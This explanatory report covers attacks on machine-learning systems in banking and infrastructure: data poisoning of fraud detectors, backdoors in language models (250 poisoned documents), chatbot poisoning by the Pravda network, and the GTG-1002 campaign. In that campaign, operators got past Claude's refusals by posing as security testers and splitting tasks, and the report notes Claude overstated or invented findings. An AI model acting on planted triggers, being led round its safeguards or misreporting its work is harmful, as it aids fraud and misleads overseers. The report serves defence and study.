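# Attacks by States and Criminals on AI Systems in Finance and Critical Infrastructure

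## How machine-learning systems are used and attacked in finance and infrastructure

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use models to stop fraudulent payments and decide who gets a loan, and electricity companies use them to predict tomorrow's demand. Anyone who can tamper with the data, or work out which inputs the model gets wrong, may be able to change what the system does without breaking into a computer in the usual sense. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces tricks against machine-learning spam filters back to 2004 and the corruption of training data in security software back to 2006.

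### One bank's fraud detector

A bank that wants to stop payments on stolen cards might hold records of several million past payments. Each record lists the amount, merchant, hour, country, and the phone or browser used. The bank later labels each payment as fraudulent or honest, based mostly on whether the cardholder complained.

A fraud-detection model f takes the details of a payment, x, and outputs a score f(x) between 0 and 1 that depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each past payment has a label y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for honest. Training adjusts the parameters to make the total gap between f(x) and y over all past payments as small as possible. If enough large purchases abroad at three in the morning turned out to be fraud, training produces something like a rule about them without anyone writing it.

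Inference happens after training, when the model scores a new payment while the customer waits at the till. The bank decides how to act on the score. For example, it might block payments that score above 0.9, allow those below 0.6 and send the rest to an analyst. Any choice of cut-offs leads to some mistakes, because lowering them stops more fraud but also more honest customers.

Fraudsters change their habits, so every few weeks the bank adds recent payments and their labels to its training data and retrains the model. The new labels depend partly on what the old model did. If it let a fraudulent payment through and nobody disputed it, that payment is labelled honest in the next round of training. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the danger to this feedback loop, because a small error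 can persist and grow when a model's outputs return as its inputs.

### Where models make or shape decisions

Besides fraud screening, Zeng and colleagues list credit scoring, money-laundering checks, algorithmic trading and risk management. They also cover remote identity checks, in which software verifies a new customer's face over a camera. They describe models in these roles as the primary decision-makers, with little human oversight. That may be too strong as a general description, because they draw on research papers rather than inspections of banks, and some commercial systems do involve people in decisions. For example, a phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues discuss passes its uncertain cases to human analysts.

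Grid operators use machine-learning models to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, and industrial operators use them to detect failing equipment from sensor readings. A forecast often only informs a decision made by a person or an older control program, so the harm from a wrong forecast depends on how that person or program responds. According to *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), research on fooling models has largely been separate from research on the security of computer-controlled machinery, and researchers have a limited understanding of how a manipulated model affects the system as a whole.

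Operators can also easily overlook some models, and they will not consider who can influence a model they do not know about. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) draws attention to tools that contain a learned component but give no outward sign of it.

### Aim, access and knowledge

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by, among other things, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can touch and what the attacker knows.

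Attackers' aims follow the usual division in computer security. An attack on integrity produces a wrong answer that suits the attacker, such as a score of 0.2 for a payment on a stolen card. An attack on availability makes the detector useless to the bank, for instance by causing so many false alarms that analysts cannot keep up. An attack on confidentiality extracts something the bank keeps secret, such as customer records from the training data or the workings of the model. Vassilev and colleagues call this category "privacy", as is usual in their field. For generative AI (models that produce text or images), they add misuse enablement, which means getting round the restrictions an owner has placed on a system.

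They list six capabilities that matter against a predictive system like the fraud detector: access to the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at inference, and the ability to submit queries and see the answers. A thief with a stolen card and no inside help has some of these. He chooses most of the details of the payment and learns whether it went through. Today's payments also become next month's training records, so he has a little influence over the training data too, though the label usually depends on the cardholder.

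Attacks on machine-learning systems differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and model design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can only try inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows which payment details a bank feeds into its model but not the model's parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks because they represent the worst case, while Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical.

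They add that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to get an input past a model. Making that many queries is easy against a public image-labelling service but looks much harder against a bank, where every query is a payment from an account that the bank can freeze, and the attacker learns only whether the payment was approved or declined. This makes it attractive to test inputs first on a surrogate model, which approximates the target.

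### Where each attack enters

The main kinds of attack touch the fraud detector at different points.

| Point of entry | Attack | What the attacker needs | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments and their labels | Data poisoning | Influence over some training records | After training, the model errs as the attacker wants |
| Past payments, then a live one | Backdoor | Usually, influence over training records and over a later payment | The model works normally until a payment carries the chosen trigger |
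| A live payment | Evasion | Control of that payment's details | Fraud gets a low score |
| Libraries, packages and model files | Code compromise | A way into software that the bank installs | Anything the software is able to do, including changing scores |
| Messages and documents that an analyst's AI assistant reads | Prompt injection | Text in one of them | The assistant follows the attacker's instructions |

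Prompt injection is possible only if a language model is used alongside the detector, such as one that summarises suspicious cases for the analyst. An attack could do more harm if that model is an agent, an AI system that acts through tools, because it could release a payment itself. Power grids and factories also face false data injection, in which an attacker alters sensor readings so that a control system miscalculates the state of the physical process.

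Zeng and colleagues divide attacks on financial systems more finely, into seventeen subtypes. Six occur during training and updating, and three of those involve several institutions jointly training a model without sharing their records, while one sends in corrupted updates. Four occur at inference, and the remaining seven in daily operation: four forms of prompt injection and three ways of faking a face for an identity check. The survey omits code compromise because it excludes conventional cybersecurity that involves no learning algorithm. That scope makes sense for a survey of algorithms, but it would be a poor guide for a bank deciding what to guard, because an altered library can change a fraud score just as altered data can. NIST's taxonomy does include control of the source code.

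### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

News reports use "AI attack" for several different things. The most common mistake is to apply the term to ordinary crime or espionage in which the attacker uses AI as a tool. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one such case. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, used Claude in a series of break-ins. At one energy company, they claimed to be able to control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. If the claim is true, this was a serious intrusion into infrastructure. But Anthropic's account doesn't involve any model that the energy company relied on, so it doesn't describe an attack on an AI system.

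Model theft is also a separate matter. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic accuses operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting Claude's answers in bulk, over more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to improve Alibaba's own models. This kind of copying, which the industry calls distillation, may cost the owner a great deal, but other customers still get the same answers as before. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that extracting a model is often a step toward other attacks, since a thief with a good copy of a fraud detector can study it at leisure.

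Accidents do not count as attacks because nobody intends them. For example, a detector might start missing fraud in December because honest customers shop differently before Christmas. To the bank, this failure can at first look like an attack, since both can appear as a rise in losses that the model did not predict.

The hardest case for these distinctions is an espionage campaign that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected it in mid-September 2025. The operators had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In a shorter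 post with the same title, the company says that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work. The operators got round that training by posing as staff of a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests, and by splitting the job into pieces that each looked harmless. This was an attack on Claude, and in NIST's terms it was misuse enablement. It was not prompt injection in the sense used above, because the operators were Claude's users and did not need to hide instructions in something it read.

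Lying to a model to get its help can reasonably be called an attack, because the model's refusals are a technical defence built into the product, and the operators had to defeat that defence before they could do anything else. Critics could argue, with some justification, that this stretches the word, since lying to get a tool is like buying a crowbar under a false name.

The attackers used AI against the 30 organisations, but Anthropic does not describe any bank's fraud model giving a wrong answer or any plant's sensors giving a false reading. GTG-1002 therefore does not count as an attack on AI in finance or infrastructure, even though the targets included financial institutions. The account is Anthropic's own and does not name the victims. Anthropic does acknowledge, unflatteringly for its own product, that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators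 had to check its results.

### States, criminals and the groups between

A state actor is part of a government, such as an intelligence service or a military unit. A state-linked actor is a group that investigators have tied to a government but not shown to be part of it. It may be a contractor, or a gang that officials steer or tolerate. Whether a state is responsible for such a proxy's actions is a legal question. A criminal actor works for money, with no known direction from a state. Hacktivists act for a political cause and don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

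Whether to call a group a "state actor" or "state-linked" depends on the evidence as much as on the group. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Western intelligence agencies attribute the hacking group Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. If they are right, Midnight Blizzard is a state actor. Anthropic says only that its findings about an operator it tracks as GTG-20006 are consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard. On that evidence alone, the operator can only be called "state-linked". Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because individuals with AI tools now run campaigns that a year earlier would have taken many skilled people.

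### Grades of evidence

Claims about attacks on AI rest on very different evidence. A documented case is an attack that worked on a system in real use, according to the victim, an investigator, a court or a government. An attempt is reported by the same kinds of source, but it failed or its outcome is unknown. A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out to show that it is possible. A hypothetical attack is one that someone has argued is possible but nobody has shown on that kind of system.

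The American identity-checking service ID.me provides examples of the first two. Vassilev and colleagues report that the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. In 2022, federal prosecutors described a New Jersey man who had got fake driver's licences verified as part of a 2.5-million-dollar unemployment fraud. The prosecution is evidence that at least one person got through, but neither it nor the count of attempts gives a success rate.

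Documented cases are generally a poor guide to how common attacks are. Martin notes that Anthropic's 2026 report gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects, and Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases over typical ones. A bank that loses money because an attacker fooled its model also has little reason to announce it, so a lack of public cases is only weak evidence that attacks aren't happening.

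Demonstrated attacks also vary in how much they reveal about real risk. Researchers got past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint, a product in use, which is better evidence of that risk than a test on a public dataset. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* urges the whole field to find real systems and show a specific harm, instead of imagining an application and attacking that.

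Much of the research on finance has not been tested on working systems. Kure and colleagues (2025), whose experiment is summarised in a survey by Zeng and colleagues, flipped 5 per cent of the labels in a set of insurance claims, and the share of fraud that the model caught fell from 88 to 47 per cent. They used financial data, but not an insurer's working system. Zhan and colleagues (2024) used synthetic data with two dimensions. They added a few bad examples to each round of retraining and raised the error rate from zero to 30 per cent by the fifteenth round. According to the survey, this method transfers to models of credit default and fraud. It might, since those models also retrain on recent records, but a real fraud model has far more than two inputs, and banks have other checks on what enters their training data. The attack therefore remains hypothetical for banks until someone tries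 it on payments.

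## Data poisoning of fraud detectors and other models

The experiments by Kure, Zhan and their colleagues both used data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model is trained on. Banks are vulnerable to this because they keep retraining their fraud detectors on payments that those detectors have let through.

### The attacker's problem

Researchers often write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. Let C stand for the bank's clean records, P for the records that the attacker contributes, and θ for the parameters of the fraud model f. The bank trains as usual, without knowing which records are which:

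θ(P) = the θ that minimises the total loss(f_θ(x), y) over all records (x, y) in C and P

The attacker chooses P to maximize his gain, G(θ(P)), within a limit on how many records he can contribute. For a thief, G might be the money he can steal through later payments that the retrained model scores as legitimate. For someone who wants the detector switched off, G might be the number of false alarms.

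To judge how well a set of poisoning transactions P would work, the attacker has to predict how training on it would change the bank's model. In principle, that means training a copy of the model for every P he considers. Researchers with full access to a model can often search faster by using its gradients (the direction in which each parameter would move), but a fraudster can't easily do this. He submits an amount, a recipient's account number and a time, and the bank turns these into computed quantities such as the total sent to that recipient over the past month. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* that working backwards from the quantities he wants may call for a sequence of payments that nobody could make.

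### A threshold that creeps upwards

Take a detector that looks only at the amount. The average honest payment in its training data is €100 and the average fraud is €900, and it flags anything above the midpoint, €500. A fraudster starts making payments of €480. The detector flags none of them, and if nobody complains, the bank files them as honest. Suppose they grow to 20 per cent of the honest class. The average of that class becomes

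0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 480 = 176

and the retrained detector has its threshold at (176 + 900) / 2 = 538.

The fraudster can now repeat the trick with payments just under €538. If poison still makes up 20 per cent of the honest class, the next threshold is about 543.8 and the one after that about 544.4, where it practically stops. In general, if poison priced just under the current threshold makes up a share p of the honest class, the threshold t settles where

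t = ((1 − p) × 100 + p × t + 900) / 2, which gives t = (1000 − 100p) / (2 − p)

For p = 0.2 this is 544.4, and for p = 0.01 it is about 502. Even with p = 0.5, the fraudster reaches only 633. Limiting the share of poisoned data therefore limits the shift.

The attack also makes little sense for the fraudster. If the bank trains on a million honest payments, a 20 per cent share means 250,000 undetected frauds, or €120 million stolen before the first retraining. A fraudster who can already steal that much undetected has little need for an extra €44 per payment.

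The example depends heavily on the victims not complaining. If they dispute the €480 payments, the bank relabels them as fraud, and the same records work against the fraudster. If these payments make up 20 per cent of the fraud class, the average fraud falls to €816 and the threshold to €458, below the €480 payments.

### Ways to get poison in

The fraudster in this example relied on the bank to mislabel his payments. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels on existing records himself, which requires access to the bank's database or to the people who do the labelling. With that access, he can choose the records that do the most damage. If he relabels frauds of €900 as honest until they make up 5 per cent of the honest class, the threshold moves to €520, while payments of €480 at the same share would only move it to about €510.

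The fraudster can also poison the model without false labels. He could send €480 back and forth between accounts he owns. These payments are not fraudulent and the bank labels them correctly, so checking every label by hand would reveal nothing wrong, but enough of them would still raise the average to 176.

A backdoor requires a model more flexible than a single threshold. The attacker plants a feature that honest customers rarely produce, such as odd wording in the payment reference, in many records labeled "honest". The trained model then treats that wording as strong evidence of honesty and behaves normally on everything else, so the attacker can wait and use the wording once, on a large payment.

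Federated learning, in which several banks train one model without pooling their records, gives attackers a different way to poison a model. Each bank sends only the parameter changes that result from its own data, and a coordinator averages them. A dishonest or hacked bank can send invented changes instead. If nine banks report +1 for some parameter and the tenth sends −19, the average is −1, so one bank has reversed the direction of the change. The coordinator can stop such a crude attack by capping the size of each update. In the research that Zeng and colleagues survey, attackers respond by keeping their updates statistically similar to honest ones, or by pushing gently in the same direction round after round until the shared model drifts. Other attackers alter only a few influential parameters, or plant a backdoor through their updates.

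(Someone who can simply replace the finished model file doesn't need any of this, but that is code compromise.)

### The Milan experiments

Paladini and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested data poisoning on two sets of real transfers from one Italian bank, about 584,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. Experts had checked that both sets contained only legitimate transfers, so the researchers had to generate most of the frauds themselves, up to roughly 1 per cent of the total. They took some real frauds from another file of 627 transfers.

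They built six detectors on the later set, all of types common in the research literature. Each caught more than 90 per cent of ordinary fraud but raised many false alarms. At best, about one in five flagged transfers was fraudulent. The simulated attacker used the earlier set to train a surrogate model.

This attacker has malware on the devices of thirty customers, so he can watch their payments and send transfers in their names. For each victim, he drafts a transfer whose hour and amount fit the victim's habits and tests it on the surrogate. If the surrogate flags the transfer, he lowers the amount and tries again. He submits whatever passes. If the bank's detector catches a fraud, the bank protects that customer and the attacker can't target them again. Otherwise, the bank records the transfer as legitimate and retrains the detector after one or two weeks, and the attacker targets the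 customer again. The simulation covered two months and three strategies, from cautious to greedy, with results averaged over three runs of each.

They also ran black-box, gray-box and white-box versions of the attack. The black-box attacker knew only some of his victims' past payments, while the gray-box attacker also knew which features the detector used and when it retrained. The detectors never caught the white-box attacker, who stole just over a million euros against one of them. When the attacker knew less, his surrogate rejected about nine in ten of his draft payments, and the bank's detector passed between 49 and 83 per cent of those he submitted. The bank eventually protected between 53 and 91 per cent of the victims, but the attacker still took between €42,000 and €388,000 on average. Knowing the features did not consistently help him.

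Paladini and colleagues then tested a defence. Before each training run, the bank takes random honest transfers and keeps their amount and time, which a careful thief would imitate anyway. It replaces details he can't easily imitate, such as the recipient's account, the IP address and the login session. It then labels the altered transfers that the current detector misses as fraud and trains on them. The table shows how much the greedy attacker stole, in thousands of euros, when the bank retrained every two weeks.

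| Detector | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, defended | White-box, no defence | White-box, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 239 | 36 | 871 | 361 |
| Support vector machine (here, a straight-line boundary) | 350 | 31 | 1,029 | 162 |
| Neural network | 273 | 151 | 488 | 375 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 65 | 4 | 347 | 127 |
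| XGBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | 265 | 0 | 468 | 146 |
| Random forest combined with an anomaly detector | 63 | 55 | 280 | 210 |

The defence mostly works by catching the first attempt. If the first fraud gets through, the later and larger ones are much harder to stop. The combined detector in the last row benefited least, and in one black-box setting the attacker stole 32 per cent more with the defence than without it. The defence also gives the bank 13 to 83 per cent more false alarms, depending on the detector, which is a lot given that most of the detectors' alarms were already false.

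It's less clear how much of the stolen money was due to poisoning. By the researchers' count, the frauds that entered the data in the black-box and gray-box runs made up only about 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of all transactions. In the midpoint example, a share that small would move the threshold by about four cents. Real detectors are more sensitive than that, because they treat different kinds of payment differently and the ones in this study gave recent payments extra weight. But the detectors also compare each transfer with the customer's past ones, so an undetected fraud probably makes the next one to the same account look more familiar even if the bank never retrains. Some of the stolen money also comes from evasion alone, which members of the same group had shown to work in an earlier study.

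A comparison with a detector that never retrains would have helped to separate these effects. Paladini and colleagues instead compared weekly with fortnightly retraining, and mostly found no substantial difference. But against the neural network, a white-box attacker stole almost twice as much when the bank retrained weekly, which looks like poisoning.

The simulation also assumes that the bank protects a victim only when the detector flags a transfer. The researchers argue that this is reasonable because bank staff usually review only flagged transfers. But customers read their statements, and someone who loses several thousand euros will probably call the bank within two months. The bank would then freeze the account and relabel the transfers as fraud. The sums stolen in the simulation are therefore better read as what a thief could take from inattentive customers. The attacker's data also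 came from the same bank as the detectors' data, and Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made his surrogate model unrealistically good.

### How much poison a language model needs

In the midpoint example, a bank could protect itself by adding honest data. Researchers used to assume that the amount of data similarly protected large language models, which learn from hundreds of billions of words or more. They thought an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would be an enormous amount in a collection that large.

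Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The backdoor worked if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise wrote normally.

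The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned finished chat models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose staff an attacker might infiltrate. If the result carries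 over, a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own case notes would gain little protection from having more notes.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text and help explain the large difference from the midpoint detector. The trigger's rarity probably also matters. In the midpoint detector, honest payments and poison shared one average, so each honest payment diluted the attack. Ordinary text never uses the trigger phrase, so it has little effect on what the model learns should follow it.

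The study's force comes largely from how few documents the attack needed, but it is easy to read too much into that result. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, and they chose that effect partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model something more useful to a criminal, such as approving a particular company's invoices. They also put the poison into the training data themselves, so the study doesn't show that an attacker's documents would survive a developer's filtering, though they cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Nor did they check whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Earlier research on this is inconclusive,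 and in their own German test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Propagandists also try to influence models through public text by publishing articles for chatbots to pick up, but they need no trigger and want the effect to show all the time.

### Cases outside finance

Email filters have the longest record of poisoning attempts, since their training data comes partly from strangers. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. An attacker could also stop a victim from receiving a specific email. SpamBayes keeps a separate score for each word, so the attacker can shift thousands of small averages instead of one big one.

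Real attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter followed. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let such messages through. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He was in a good position to know, because he led Google's anti-abuse research, according to the programme note for his talk *How to Successfully Harness Machine Learning to Combat Fraud and Abuse*. These attempts by criminals are well documented, but he doesn't say whether any of the four shifted the filter.

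He also describes people who abuse feedback to get something legitimate punished. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to lower its standing in the app stores. A fraud detector learns from complaints, so in theory a rival could organise false disputes against a merchant.

The VirusTotal case is less clear. VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file to check whether many antivirus products flag it, and security companies use the uploads as data. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes a case study credited to researchers at the antivirus company McAfee. They noticed a batch of similar ransomware files with the same compile time, and found that someone had used a tool to mutate one original into many variants. Some of the variants wouldn't run but were still classified as the same ransomware family.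 AVID categorizes this as poisoning, and somebody does seem to have put junk into a shared source of training data, but the effect on any model is much less certain. Antivirus products can match a broken file to a known family because its code is similar, even if no model has been corrupted. The motive is also unknown, and whoever did it may only have wanted to see which variants got past the scanners.

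AVID's entry copies a case study from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The security company Trend Micro says it has contributed another case study, which it describes as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack" against a cloud-hosted model. That description could fit an experiment as well as a crime, so the attack can't count as a documented case without further evidence.

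Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous example of data poisoning, though it may not have been poisoned. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 for users aged 18 to 24, and within a day it was denying the Holocaust. BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours and apologised. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". According to PCWorld, he did not explain how the attack worked, but many believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it both parroted the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. This was poisoning if Tay learned the phrases and later used them with other people, but not if it only repeated them on request, which would not have involved its training data. Microsoft acknowledged an attack, but its statement does not show which of these happened.

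None of these cases involves a bank's fraud model or a power company's forecasts. Zeng and colleagues collect studies of poisoned credit, fraud and forecasting models, but those studies and the Milan work are research, not real incidents.

### Why a bank might not notice

A bank whose training data has been poisoned may well believe that its fraud detector works. Banks normally test a new model on recent payments that they kept out of training. If undisputed frauds are labeled "honest" in the training data, they are labeled that way in the test data too. When the model lets them through, the test counts this as correct, and the measured accuracy may even go up.

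Attackers can also poison very few records. Thirty victims among more than 58,000 customers barely affect the overall error rate. Paladini and colleagues warn that a slow attacker could continue for a long time before the bank had enough bad transactions to see a drop in performance. When losses do rise, staff could attribute them to more ordinary causes, such as new habits among customers.

Backdoors are even harder to notice, because the model makes no unusual mistakes until someone uses the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability. They also behaved normally when given phrases that only resembled the trigger, so a tester would need to guess it almost exactly.

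One defence is to search the training data for records that look odd, which works against crude poisoning. Paladini and colleagues tried two such filters against their attacker and found no consistent benefit, because the attacker had designed the transfers to look like the victim's own.

### What provenance and test sets can catch

Data provenance means keeping a record of where each training example came from, who or what labelled it, and whether anyone has changed it since. With such records, a bank can find flipped labels, because the label in the training file no longer matches the one in the original complaint. It can also see when an unusual number of new examples come from one source. After an attack, it knows which examples to remove before it retrains the model, which matters if an intruder has left poisoned data behind. MITRE lists poisoned training data among the ways attackers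 keep a foothold in a system.

Good records would not have stopped the Milan attacker, however. His transfers came from real customers' accounts through the bank's own website, and the bank itself labeled them honest. A delay would probably help more against him. If the bank waited two or three months before treating an undisputed payment as honest, most victims would have had time to read their statements. But the detector would also learn about honest customers' new habits that much later.

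Bursztein recommends three further measures. The first is to limit how much any one user or small group can contribute to the training data. In the midpoint example, a cap that cut the fraudster's share from 20 to 1 per cent would hold the threshold at 502. A cap on share protects much less against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents.

His second measure is to run the new model alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their results. After the first round of poisoning, the two versions of the midpoint detector classify every payment between €500 and €538 differently, and an analyst who pulled those payments would find the frauds among them. By the third retraining, the threshold moves by less than a euro, so a bank that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor could miss a slow attack. The bank should also keep an old model from a period it trusts and compare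 new models with that.

Finally, Bursztein suggests a "golden" set of carefully checked examples, both attacks and normal cases, which every new model must classify correctly before it goes into use. Since the labels in this set don't come from the daily stream of payments, undisputed fraud can't corrupt them. However, the set only reveals errors on the examples it contains. Frauds of €510 and €530 would expose the poisoned threshold of 538, but a model with that threshold would pass a test made up of typical frauds around €900. No such set will contain a trigger that only the attacker knows. The set also goes out of date, and anyone who updates it with recent payments must make sure that none of them are poisoned.

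Zeng and colleagues note that researchers have tested many defences for financial models only on simplified benchmarks. The Milan defence was tested more realistically, on real payment histories, but not yet against a thief who adapts to it over months or with customers who ring the bank.

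## State and commercial content planted for chatbots

A chatbot is easier to poison than a bank's fraud detector because it draws on the public web, where anyone can publish. To poison the fraud detector, an attacker has to get records into the bank's own data. A government might want chatbots to repeat its account of a war, and a company might want them to recommend its products.

### Two routes to an answer

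Published text can reach a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. If the developer includes a page in the training data, training slightly changes the model's parameters, and the page can then affect answers without the chatbot looking it up. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged; the chatbot searches the web when a user asks a question and gives the pages it finds to the language model along with the question.

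If a chatbot searches the web and finds a false article saying that a bank has collapsed, its operator can block the site, and the next answer will no longer draw on it. Blocking the site does not help if the model learned the claim in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes a full and very expensive retraining as the only fix, which is probably too strong. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, and a chatbot that also searches the web may find a correction, though neither is as dependable as blocking a site.

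Retrieval is also easier to test than training. Many chatbots list the pages they found, although a link doesn't prove that the page changed the answer. Text learned in training leaves no link, but a tester can give a model the first sentence of an article and see whether it continues word for word. If it does, the model was trained on the text, but it may not repeat the article's claims in answer to ordinary questions. To test whether the text has that effect, researchers need to train one copy of the model with it and another without it, which outsiders can't do with a commercial chatbot.

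### The Pravda network and two audits

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and one of the English-language ones has about 955 visitors a month, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

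The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably aimed at language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The inference is reasonable, but people paid by volume would also publish millions of articles that nobody reads. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. According to NewsGuard, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". He was describing his own methods, however, and NewsGuard doesn't show that he runs Pravda.

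NewsGuard and Alyukov's team both tested whether chatbots repeat the network's claims, and got very different results.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, all from brands that NewsGuard also tested |
| Claims | 15 false claims that Pravda had spread | 13: five from NewsGuard, three widely debunked, five obscure |
| Wording | A neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request meant to produce misinformation | A neutral yes-or-no question, with a request for sources |
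| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.55 per cent (about 151) | 5 per cent (21) |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12 per cent (56) | 8 per cent (34) |

The last row suggests that the two tests differ less in how often Pravda turns up than in what the chatbots do with it. Much of that difference probably comes from how the questions were worded. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots falsely said that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. If NewsGuard's neutral questions had also drawn false answers only 5 per cent of the time, the other two kinds would have to average about 48 per cent to produce its total, which seems quite possible for questions designed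 to mislead the chatbot. But wording can't explain the whole difference, because four of the ten chatbots also said yes when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

The measured rate also depends on how answers are scored. In 20 of the answers that Alyukov and colleagues did not count as support, the chatbot cited Pravda and said the claim was unverified or that reports conflicted. Some of these might have counted as misinformation under NewsGuard's rule on caveats. Counting all 20 would roughly double the 5 per cent rate.

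Timing may also have helped the chatbots. NewsGuard published its report in March 2025, so when Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April, a chatbot with web search could find NewsGuard's statement that the five borrowed claims were false. In an informal test that the University of Technology Sydney published that November (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the Truth Social and Azov claims and linked to fact-checkers.

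The academic sample is smaller than it looks because Alyukov and colleagues put each question to each chatbot eight times, and most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time. The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025) shows that Microsoft's Copilot cited Pravda all eight times on three questions. All 34 citations came from five of the 52 chatbot-question pairs, so a slightly different list of questions could have changed the rate considerably. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users receive Russian falsehoods.

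These tests also don't measure Pravda's own effect. At least 95 of the answers that NewsGuard found repeating a claim did not link to Pravda, though two of its ten chatbots never cite sources. In the other test, Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false confirmations and never cited Pravda. Pravda copies its material, so a chatbot could have picked up the same claims elsewhere, or it could have guessed.

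### Grooming or a shortage of good sources

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects that reputable sources barely cover. Chatbots cited Pravda only in response to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and never in response to the three broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. They argue that if grooming worked, chatbots would cite Pravda in response to all kinds of questions.

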